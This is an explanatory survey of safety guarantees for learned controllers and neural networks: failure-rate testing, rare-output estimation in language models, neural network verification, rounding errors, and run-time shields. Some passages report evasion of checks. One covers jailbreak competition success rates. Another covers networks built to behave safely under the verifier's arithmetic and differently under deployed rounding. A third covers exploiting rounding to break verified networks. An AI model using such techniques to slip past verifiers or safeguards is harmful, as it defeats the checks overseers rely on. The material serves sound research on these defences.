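*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a chance constraint to each action. The method computes an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks a rule, then picks the best action whose bound is below a set limit. It requires labelled test data, an estimate of how common each kind of situation is, and a default action that is known to be safe. In reinforcement learning experiments, it had 3 collisions in 10 million actions. At similar performance, versions of PPO-Lag, a standard method that limits average cost, had between 1,000 and 3,000. Even at the lower rate, another million actions would have about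 a 26% chance of at least one collision.

A guarantee can also combine two of these forms. In simulations of diabetes treatment, Thomas and colleagues used an algorithm that adjusts insulin doses and, with a chosen probability, avoids any new treatment that would increase the average amount of dangerously low blood sugar. It never made this mistake in 200 simulated trials, while a standard algorithm often did. But the constraint is on an average, so a patient could still have a dangerous day under a treatment that meets it.

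### What failure-free tests can show

If a system fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After n tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at most one in a million takes about three million tests if the system passes them all, or about 4.7 million if it fails one.

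The number of tests must also far exceed the number of uses. To keep the chance of any failure in N uses below 1%, the failure probability per use, p, must be at most about 0.01/N, which takes 300N tests without a failure to establish. A system that will run a million times would need 300 million tests.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similarly modest conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If someone starts with no idea of the failure rate and then sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it runs another 1,000 hours without failing is only about one half.

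*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates that a fleet of driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than American drivers' rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a software update during that time would change the system being tested.

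The limit for large airliners is much stricter. Under aviation guidance, any failure condition that could destroy the aircraft should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing can't establish failure rates this low for software.

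Butler and Finelli also reject the usual way to infer failure rates too low to observe, which is to multiply the failure probabilities of separate parts. If two parts each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ and fail independently, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. But identical copies of a program share the same bugs, and separately written versions can fail on the same hard cases. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that the versions fail independently at such low rates. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of two AI filters in series also assumes that they fail independently.

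All of these calculations assume that the tests represent real use. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use sampled runs to bound how often a learned controller violates its constraints. They assume that training runs represent deployment runs and call this assumption trivial, but in their introduction they list differences between training and deployment among the obstacles to meeting safety constraints.

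### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some researchers try to estimate the probability of rare failures from more common events. Jones and colleagues measure the probability that each query in a small test set gets a harmful answer, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend the curve to larger sets of queries.

The curve assumes that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries gets a harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the highest probability should reach 10⁻² among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ among 100,000. Sampling one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers.

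The experiments covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 AI-written queries for each. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability of any harmful answer. None covered attackers who adapt to the model, or queries from a different source.

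In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate failure rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ in tiny models with one, two or four layers. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token, given random text from one of eight distributions. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, then limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

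The most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. They search for inputs that favour the target token, sample those more often, and give them less weight to compensate. If an input is drawn 10,000 times as often as normal, each failure it causes counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. These methods must find at least one input that causes the failure. Otherwise they estimate the failure rate as zero, which is the most dangerous possible error.

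Another method splits the network's internal vector for each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial vectors. It doesn't have to find an input that causes the failure, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. It was less accurate than importance sampling in these experiments. Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because finding an input that causes a failure can be infeasible even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. For example, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard hash function, but anyone can estimate the probability of that output by treating the function's outputs as random.

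*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks a rare event into stages. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ can be the last of nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before, so each stage is common enough to measure. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than the two-part method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equal on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the two-part method could score better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have.

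These are estimates for single tokens, not proved bounds. As Wu and Hilton acknowledge, a developer could easily filter out one dangerous token, but the failures people worry about usually involve long texts or interaction with the outside world.

Wu and Hilton also suggest looking for failures that never appear in ordinary tests by using a test distribution wide enough to include every input the model could meet. If a model without randomness had an average failure rate below the probability of every single input, the earlier bound for single inputs would imply that it never fails. But with 100-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, some prompt must have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ or less, so the failure rate would have to be below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, and the experiments stopped at 10⁻⁹.

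### When is a small probability enough?

No physical system has zero risk. A proof that a car always stops in time holds only if its brakes work, and brakes sometimes fail. If they fail once in 100 million hours, it makes little difference whether the software causes a crash once in a trillion hours or never. This is a good reason to accept a numerical limit on failures, as aviation does, if the number is right for the conditions of use.

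Aviation treats software differently from parts that wear out. Engineers can measure how often a valve or a sensor fails, but aviation's software standard, DO-178C, specifies how to develop and check a program rather than a maximum failure rate. A neural network without randomness is more like software than a valve, because it fails every time it receives the same bad input, so its failure rate is the rate at which such inputs arrive.

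A change in inputs can change the failure rate, but sometimes only by a limited amount. If no input becomes more than C times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate rises at most C-fold. For example, if fog becomes ten times as common and no input increases by a larger factor, a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000. This limit doesn't apply when an adversary can send the same bad input every time.

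Results from Gray Swan's public competitions, in which people try to get models to break their rules, suggest that the risk can be very uneven. The competition tracker counts 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, but they averaged 133 successes each. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, anyone who made 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Either most participants made few attempts, or some were much better than others. Someone who has found a prompt that works can expect to succeed at that prompt's rate, not the average rate.

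Persistence helps an attacker even without such a prompt. In the November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts are independent, an attacker has a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a thousand. A company could limit each account to ten attempts, but that would do little against someone who can open a hundred accounts.

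## How is the reachable set of a neural network computed?

*SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) expresses a worst-case guarantee for a neural network as an implication: whenever an input x meets condition Q, the output f(x) meets condition R. For the steering network described earlier, Q could allow every strength of fog, and R could limit the steering error.

A verifier can search for an input that breaks the implication, or it can compute an over-approximation of the possible outputs and check that every output in it meets R. Exact searches become slow on large networks, while over-approximations are faster but less conclusive.

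### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a made-up network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which can each be anything from 0 to 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so y is the distance between the two inputs and never exceeds 1. Suppose any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The network is therefore safe, and the verifier must prove this.

*Interval arithmetic* tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of x₂ − x₁. Adding the two ranges gives a range of 0 to 2 for y, which includes unsafe values, so the proof fails. The range extends to 2 because interval arithmetic ignores the relationship between the two differences. Each is the negative of the other, so they can't both equal 1, as an output of 2 would require.

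Linear bounds keep it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2

Applying this to both terms gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the bound is exact. It proves that the network is safe.

### Lines, zonotopes and stars

CROWN, a widely used method, applies linear bounds to deeper networks. It starts at the output and works back through the layers, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, until the bound depends only on the inputs. If a ReLU's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line can be λz for any λ from 0 to 1.

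The choice of λ can greatly affect how tight the bound is. In the small network, using λ = 1 for one ReLU and λ = 0 for the other gives y ≥ x₁ − x₂, which allows outputs as low as −1. Using the same λ for both gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. A successor, α-CROWN, searches for good values of λ by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

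A *zonotope* is a set of points made from a centre plus multiples of some fixed vectors, where each multiple can be anything from −1 to 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Let z stand for x₁ − x₂. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) always lies between z/2 and z/2 + 1/2, so a zonotope method replaces it with

z/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4

where e₁ is an unknown number from −1 to 1. The other ReLU becomes −z/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4. The sum is 1/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/4, which lies between 0 and 1, so this method also proves safety. Zonotopes pass through a network's multiplications and additions without any loss. But each ReLU whose input could have either sign adds another unknown, and the method treats these unknowns as independent even when they aren't.

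A *star set* also has a centre and vectors, but it can put linear inequalities on the multiples of those vectors. This lets a verifier cut the set at the point where a ReLU switches from zero to positive. In the small network, one star covers the inputs with x₁ ≥ x₂, where y = x₁ − x₂, and another covers the rest, where y = x₂ − x₁. Together they give the exact reachable set. The method can also find every input that makes an unsafe network fail.

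Finding the exact reachable set can take a lot of computation, because each ReLU that could switch may double the number of stars. A network with 300 such ReLUs could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ stars, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools therefore often use approximate stars that leave out some of the cuts.

### Splitting a hard problem into easier ones

Linear bounds can also be too loose. Consider y = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), with z between −1 and 1. The output is always zero, but combining the upper line for the first term with the best lower line for the second gives only y ≤ 1/2. If outputs above 0.25 were unsafe, this bound would not be enough to prove that the output is safe.

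Treating positive and negative z separately solves the problem. ReLU(z) is exactly z when z is positive and zero when z is negative. In both cases the terms cancel.

*Branch and bound* automates this. The verifier tries a bound that is quick to compute, and if that fails, it splits the problem and tries again on each part. It stops when it has proved every part safe, found a counterexample, or run out of time.

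Splitting the inputs instead can tighten the interval arithmetic bound in the original example. Cutting both input ranges in half gives four squares. If x₁ and x₂ come from the same half, they differ by at most 0.5, so each ReLU is at most 0.5 and y is at most 1. If they come from different halves, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 1, so y is again at most 1.

Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² parts. PyRAT, one of the competing tools, therefore splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger ones. β-CROWN, another successor of CROWN, includes the conditions from each split in its linear bounds and can run quickly on graphics processors (GPUs).

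The standard test for these methods comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. It has 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs that describe the two aircraft, and five outputs that score the possible pieces of advice. Under one of its ten safety properties, the network must not advise that there is no conflict if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking four properties on every network and the other six on one network each gives 186 problems.

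When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, which had a time limit of 116 seconds, three tools solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound, found only 54 of the proofs.

### Why some networks are so hard to verify

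Deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, every exact method takes more than polynomial time on some networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) credits the NP-completeness result to Katz and colleagues (2017).

One way to see why is to turn a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r". Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then

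ReLU(r − p − q)

is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output adds up one such term for each clause, so it is zero exactly when every clause is true.

A network's inputs can also be fractions, so a second output sums ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) over all the variables p. For inputs from 0 to 1, each term is zero only at 0 and 1. If the unsafe outputs are those where both outputs are zero, the network can produce an unsafe output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

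NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many others are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built in a similar way from logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools got all of them right.

A designer can also make a network easy to verify. Francobaldi and Lombardi clip each entry of the last layer's input to limits computed by two much simpler models. The verifier then has to analyse only those models and the last layer, however complicated the rest of the network is. If the two models, the last layer and the property are all linear, the check takes polynomial time. When their training procedure succeeds, it guarantees the property, but accuracy is slightly lower than with correcting the training data and outputs.

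### Following a network round the loop

When a network controls a vehicle, a verifier computes the reachable set one step at a time, starting each step from the previous step's set. If a set includes states the vehicle cannot reach, that excess carries over into the next set and may grow. Hamilton–Jacobi methods instead work backwards from the unsafe states.

Suppose the state is a number x between −1 and 1, the controller outputs u = −x/2, and the next state is x + u. The real state halves at every step, so after ten steps it is within 0.001 of zero. Interval arithmetic does not track how u depends on x. It adds the range of u, ±0.5, to the range of x, ±1, which gives ±1.5 after one step and about ±58 after ten. Linear bounds and zonotopes can track the dependence and give the exact answer here.

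Errors can also come from the shape of the computed sets. If a system rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, a square of possible states keeps its size, but the smallest upright box around the rotated square is √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, so the width grows by the same factor again. After 20 steps, the computed box is 1,024 times as wide as the real set. Engineers call this the *wrapping effect*. A zonotope avoids the effect in this example because it can rotate with the set, but most physical systems also bend the set into shapes that a zonotope can't represent exactly.

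Splitting the starting set reduces both kinds of error. In the example with u = −x/2, cutting the starting range into 100 pieces shrinks the interval result after ten steps from about ±58 to about ±0.58. But with six dimensions, cutting each range into 100 would produce a trillion pieces.

In *Failing with Grace*, Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2023) cover a robot's safe states with small cells and use interval arithmetic to bound where the robot could be one step after starting in each cell. To save computation, they split only the cells from which it might leave the safe set. If the computed next states all lie inside the safe set, that set is invariant, so the one-step calculation covers all future steps without accumulating error. If not, the calculation still bounds how far outside the safe set the robot could go in one step, and training penalizes any overlap between the computed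 next states and the unsafe states.

Sasaki and colleagues report on ARCH-COMP, an annual comparison of tools for networks that control physical systems. In 2026, four tools were tested on 12 problems whose controllers had at most a thousand neurons. All four proved, in at most 3.2 seconds each, that a car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front suddenly slows down. The immrax proof assumed that the controller reacts continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

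Other problems were much harder:

- **Quadrotor drone.** The drone has 12 state variables and must reach a target height and stay there. CORA, which uses a curved version of zonotopes, proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when each uncertain starting value had a range 100 times narrower.
- **Pole on a cart.** The controller sends 500 commands in ten seconds, so errors have many chances to build up. CORA proved success for starting ranges 40% as wide as required in each of four dimensions, which is less than 3% of the required volume. No other tool reported a proof.
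- **Spacecraft docking.** Simulations suggest that the controller obeys its speed limit, but no tool could prove it for the full starting set. CORA's reachable set "explodes over time". JuliaReach found a proof for half the range of starting velocities.

Training a controller on sets of states instead of individual states can make it much easier to verify. In a navigation problem, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a robot controller trained on sets of states and 412 seconds to verify one trained on individual states.

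The result can also depend on the assumptions about the rest of the system. In one problem, an aircraft descends towards another while a set of networks advises its pilot, who may choose from several accelerations. CORA and CROWN-Reach considered only one choice at each step. They proved safety for an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second when the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

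### How large a network can the tools verify?

VNN-COMP tests networks on their own, without a physical system. Its main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems in 24 groups. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Time limits ranged from 20 seconds for small text classifiers to an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

| Networks | Parameters | What the tool must decide | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
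|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | Does the class stay the same across a box around reworded sentences? | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Does the advice obey the safety properties? | 186 | 100% |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Can changing one or more pixels change the class? | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Can small changes to all pixels change the class? | 200 | 80% |
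| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Can small changes to all pixels change the class? | 200 | 62% |

Almost a third of the problems come from the tiny text classifiers, so the overall 94% is weak evidence about large networks. The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of difficulty, because a huge network can be easy to verify if few of its neurons can switch between on and off across the permitted inputs.

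Verified image classifiers tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, and their guarantees cover only small changes to the image. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to verify, classifies 84% of its test images correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved that 66% of the test images stay correctly classified when every colour value changes by up to 2/255, less than 1% of the full range. A similar network classifies 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35% stay correctly classified under changes of up to 8/255.

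The transformers are far smaller than any modern language model, with only two or three layers, and their designers replaced the layer normalization that language models normally use with a simpler operation. Each colour value may change by only 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved just 123 of the 200 cases within the limit of 100 seconds per case. The designers had removed the images that a basic version of CROWN could easily verify, so the tools would do better on an unfiltered set.

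Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark can't confirm that they are correct. The benchmark's designers had also removed the images for which they could find a counterexample, so a faulty tool that declared everything safe would probably get a perfect score too. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 cases, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, though this doesn't show that its transformer results are wrong.

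VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, but a false claim of safety usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which gave one such answer. SobolBox, which searches for the extreme outputs by sampling, sometimes reports that a network is safe without having a proof, as its author acknowledges. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no wrong answers. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organizers hope eventually to require every claim of safety to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

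### When rounding breaks a proof

Even a correct verifier usually proves its results for an idealized network that computes with real numbers, whereas actual computers round after almost every operation. In single precision, a common number format, a computer evaluates 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ as 0, because it rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

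Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find counterexamples to supposed proofs. They started with MIPVerify, a verifier that in theory always gives the right answer. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just verify that its classification was safe, then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a mistake. Starting from that changed image, they made random changes of about 10⁻⁷ to the pixels until the real network misclassified it. Different programs for running the same network rounded differently, so each needed its own search.

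These failures happen very close to the boundary between classes. If a verifier proves that the correct class leads by more than the largest possible rounding error, the result also holds for the real network. The verifier also has to allow for rounding in its own calculations. Jia and Rinard warn that adjusting a tool's settings is no substitute for a proved limit on these errors.

A malicious designer can make the effect of rounding as large as they like. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on how the computer does its arithmetic. A simplified version could contain a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In the real arithmetic that the verifier uses, this neuron always outputs 1 and the network behaves well. But in single precision the neuron outputs 0, which can switch the network to entirely different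 behaviour. The attacks succeeded against every verifier tested.

Running the verifier with perfect precision wouldn't account for rounding in the deployed network. Knowing the number format isn't always enough either, because parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounded total. Interval arithmetic can cover every result if the verifier uses the orders that give the lowest and highest totals, but finding those orders takes extra computation.

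A simpler remedy is to change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest quantized networks, which can use integers instead of floating-point numbers. Integer sums are the same in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the computer can store. Szász and colleagues also suggest fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point and has a known limit on its rounding error.

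Another option is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests general-purpose software verifiers on this task. It notes that they work poorly on large networks, so some engineers return to idealized real-number models and others rely on testing instead of proofs.

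## How is a learned controller kept inside a safe set while it runs?

While the system runs, a simpler component can check each output the learned controller proposes and either let it pass or replace it. The safety proof covers only this component, so it holds whatever the controller proposes. Engineers therefore don't have to prove the controller itself safe in advance, a task that gets harder as its network grows and must be repeated after each round of retraining.

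*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the main versions of this design, which engineers call run-time assurance, safety filtering or shielding. Like any rule on outputs, a shield needs the current state and a model of the dynamics. It also needs a controlled invariant set to keep the system in, ideally the whole viability kernel.

Shields also differ in how they prevent unsafe actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three methods. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action, such as braking, for an unsafe proposal. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal. *Masking* lets the learned controller choose only from safe actions. All three methods need a check that never accepts an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

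### Switching to a backup controller

The *Simplex* design relies on a backup controller that can keep the system inside a set S of safe states. At each step, the shield does the following:

- It predicts the next state from the current state and the proposed output.
- If the next state is in S, it passes the proposal.
- Otherwise, it uses the backup controller's output for this step.

A system that starts in S never leaves it, because whenever the proposed action would take it out of S, the backup is used instead and keeps it there. For the car approaching a wall, S contains the states with v² ≤ 2bd, and the backup is full braking.

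For a complicated vehicle, it may be infeasible to compute a large S in advance. The shield can instead simulate the backup controller from the predicted next state. It accepts the proposal if the simulated vehicle reaches a small set of states known to be safe, such as being stopped, without passing through an unsafe state. This takes little computation, but the model's prediction errors grow with the length of the simulation. The simulation also checks the vehicle's state only at separate moments, so the shield needs a margin to cover what happens between them.

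The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this idea to F-16 fighter jets, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. It predicts the path the jet would take if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and it takes over when that path comes too close to the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

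Preventing collisions was the third priority in the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Pilots can switch the system off, and one said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. To find out how late the system could intervene, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded that an intervention is not a nuisance if it comes within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

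Auto GCAS has saved at least one life, but it does not rule out collisions, because it does not intervene during landing or aerial refuelling, when the jet is flying too slowly, or when a supporting system has failed. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%.

### Shields for rules about the order of events

Suppose a robot that has entered a paint shop must not enter a clean room until it has visited a washing station. A designer can write this rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for requirements about order and timing. A program then translates the rule into one bit of memory, which records whether the robot is dirty.

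The program combines this bit with a map of the building and applies the elimination method described earlier to every pair of location and bit. If a one-way corridor leads only to the clean room, the method removes the corridor for a dirty robot but keeps it for a clean one. While the robot runs, the shield blocks any move that could lead to a removed pair.

Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shields of this kind to reinforcement learning in 2018. Goodall and Belardinelli note that such a shield enforces the rule while interfering as little as possible, given a suitable model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, 2026).

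When actions have random results, a shield can allow every action whose risk is at most some number λ. The risk is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, assuming that the controller acts as safely as possible after this action. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, prove that a system with such a shield reaches an unsafe state within n steps with probability at most

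1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

For λ = 0.1 and n = 30, the bound is 96%, which guarantees almost nothing. The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a safe state, that its state is always known exactly, and that it never reaches a state where the shield allows no action. Some earlier shields always allow at least one action, because they compare each action with the safest one available. They provide no overall guarantee, because even the safest action may be very dangerous.

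### Barrier functions

A Simplex shield can switch abruptly between the learned controller and the backup, which may wear out machinery or alarm passengers. *Control barrier functions* allow a more gradual intervention. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly on the safe set, and models the system as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u

where u is the output. The rate at which h changes is then L_f h + L_g h·u. The first term is the rate of change when u is zero, and the second is the effect of the output. The function h is a control barrier function if every state in the safe set satisfies

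sup_u [L_f h + L_g h·u] ≥ −α(h)

Here sup_u is the highest value that the permitted outputs can reach or approach, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, some permitted output must stop h from falling. Further inside, h may fall, but only at a limited rate.

The shield then solves a small optimization problem at every step. It finds the u that minimizes

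‖u − u_proposed‖²

subject to L_f h + L_g h·u ≥ −α(h). If the proposal already meets this condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the shield makes the smallest change that meets it.

For the car and the wall, h can be 2bd − v². If the car's acceleration is a and α(h) = h, the condition becomes

a ≤ −b + h/(2v)

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second with b = 5, the acceleration limit is +10 at 100 metres from the wall, which is more than most cars can manage. At 50 metres the limit is −2.5, so the car must brake at half strength or more, and at 40 metres it is −5, which is full braking. A Simplex shield would let the car hold its speed until about 40 metres and then brake fully.

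The distance d alone would not work as a barrier for this car, because its rate of change is −v, which the acceleration does not directly affect. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) explains that standard barrier functions require the controller's output to appear in the first derivative of h. Newer versions relax this requirement but still need a model of the dynamics.

Barrier functions can also handle disturbances. The designer adds a disturbance term to the condition and requires a single output to satisfy the condition for every disturbance in a stated set. If the set is a box, the shield only has to check its corners, because the term is linear. A box for three independent disturbances has eight corners. As with the other methods, the main difficulty is finding a large controlled invariant set from which to build h.

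### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set from the dynamics. It starts with a margin ℓ(x), which is negative in unsafe states. For the car, the margin can be the distance to the wall. The method then looks for a *value function* V that satisfies

V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max_u V(f(x, u)) }

where f gives the next state. V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from x onwards. If V is negative, no sequence of outputs can prevent failure. For the car, V is d − v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second it is 1 metre when the wall is 41 metres away, and −10 metres when the wall is 30 metres away.

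*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a version of the shield that passes a proposed action if V is above a small threshold at the predicted next state. Otherwise, the shield takes the action that leads to the highest V. To cover disturbances, the designer replaces V(f(x, u)) with its lowest value over all permitted disturbances. The states where V is zero or positive then form the viability kernel.

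Engineers usually compute V on a grid of states, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid for the 12-variable drone in the verification competition would have 10²⁴ points, far too many to store. For larger systems, engineers therefore use simpler sets or train a neural network to approximate V.

### Can a penalty in training do the same job?

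Krasowski and colleagues tested replacement, projection and masking on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions, using five learning algorithms. All the shielding methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Performance improved further when training also penalized the learner each time the shield intervened, probably because the penalty teaches the controller to propose fewer unsafe actions.

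Goodall and Belardinelli compared a shield with two training methods that limit average cost. PPO-Lag adds an adjustable penalty to the reward, and CPO restricts each training update. The table gives the average reward for five of their ten tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CPO | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole while moving at a target speed | 171 (81%) | 152 (98%) | 31 (100%) |
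| Drive up a mountain without hitting a wall | 73 (88%) | −30 (99.5%) | 91 (100%) |
| Reach a target behind an obstacle | 34 (0%) | 15 (94%) | 23 (100%) |
| Drive to a target under a speed limit | 24.1 (7%) | 24.0 (97%) | 23.9 (100%) |
| Hop forward without falling | 624 (0%) | 1,005 (98%) | 1,000 (100%) |

In the obstacle task, PPO-Lag earned the most reward and broke the safety rule every time. CPO was much safer but still had about a 6% chance of breaking the rule.

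The shield reduced reward by anywhere from nothing to most of what was available. In the pole task, the shielded controller earned about a fifth as much reward as CPO. In the hopping task, the shield overrode the learned controller at every step, so the perfect safety record came entirely from the backup controller. Because the backup controller only stabilizes the robot around a fixed posture, the robot collected the full reward for not falling but hardly any for moving forward.

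The comparison is also uneven because the shield started with a safe backup controller and an invariant set, which PPO-Lag and CPO did not have. The figures describe the end of training, and some violations occurred early on, before the shield had an accurate model of the dynamics.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest that developers could discard a shield once training has found a good controller. This may be risky, because Goodall and Belardinelli found that their learned controllers were still unsafe without the shield at the end of training.

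### When the dynamics or the safe set are learned

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield learns the dynamics with *Gaussian processes*, statistical models that give both a prediction and its uncertainty. Before passing a proposal, the shield predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over at the next step. For each future step, it computes an ellipsoid that should contain the state with high probability. It passes the proposal if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last also lies in the invariant set.

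If each check has a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the system stays safe for 1,000 steps with probability at least 90%. This guarantee is probabilistic rather than worst-case, and it holds only if the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate and the real distribution of states is close to the assumed bell curve.

Other methods learn the barrier or the value function. Bouvier and colleagues point out that as the controller gets safer, it produces fewer violations from which to learn a certificate. A learned barrier can also look correct on every sampled state and still be wrong elsewhere. A verifier can restore the worst-case guarantee by proving the barrier condition over the whole safe set, but this requires a model of the dynamics and a network small enough to verify.

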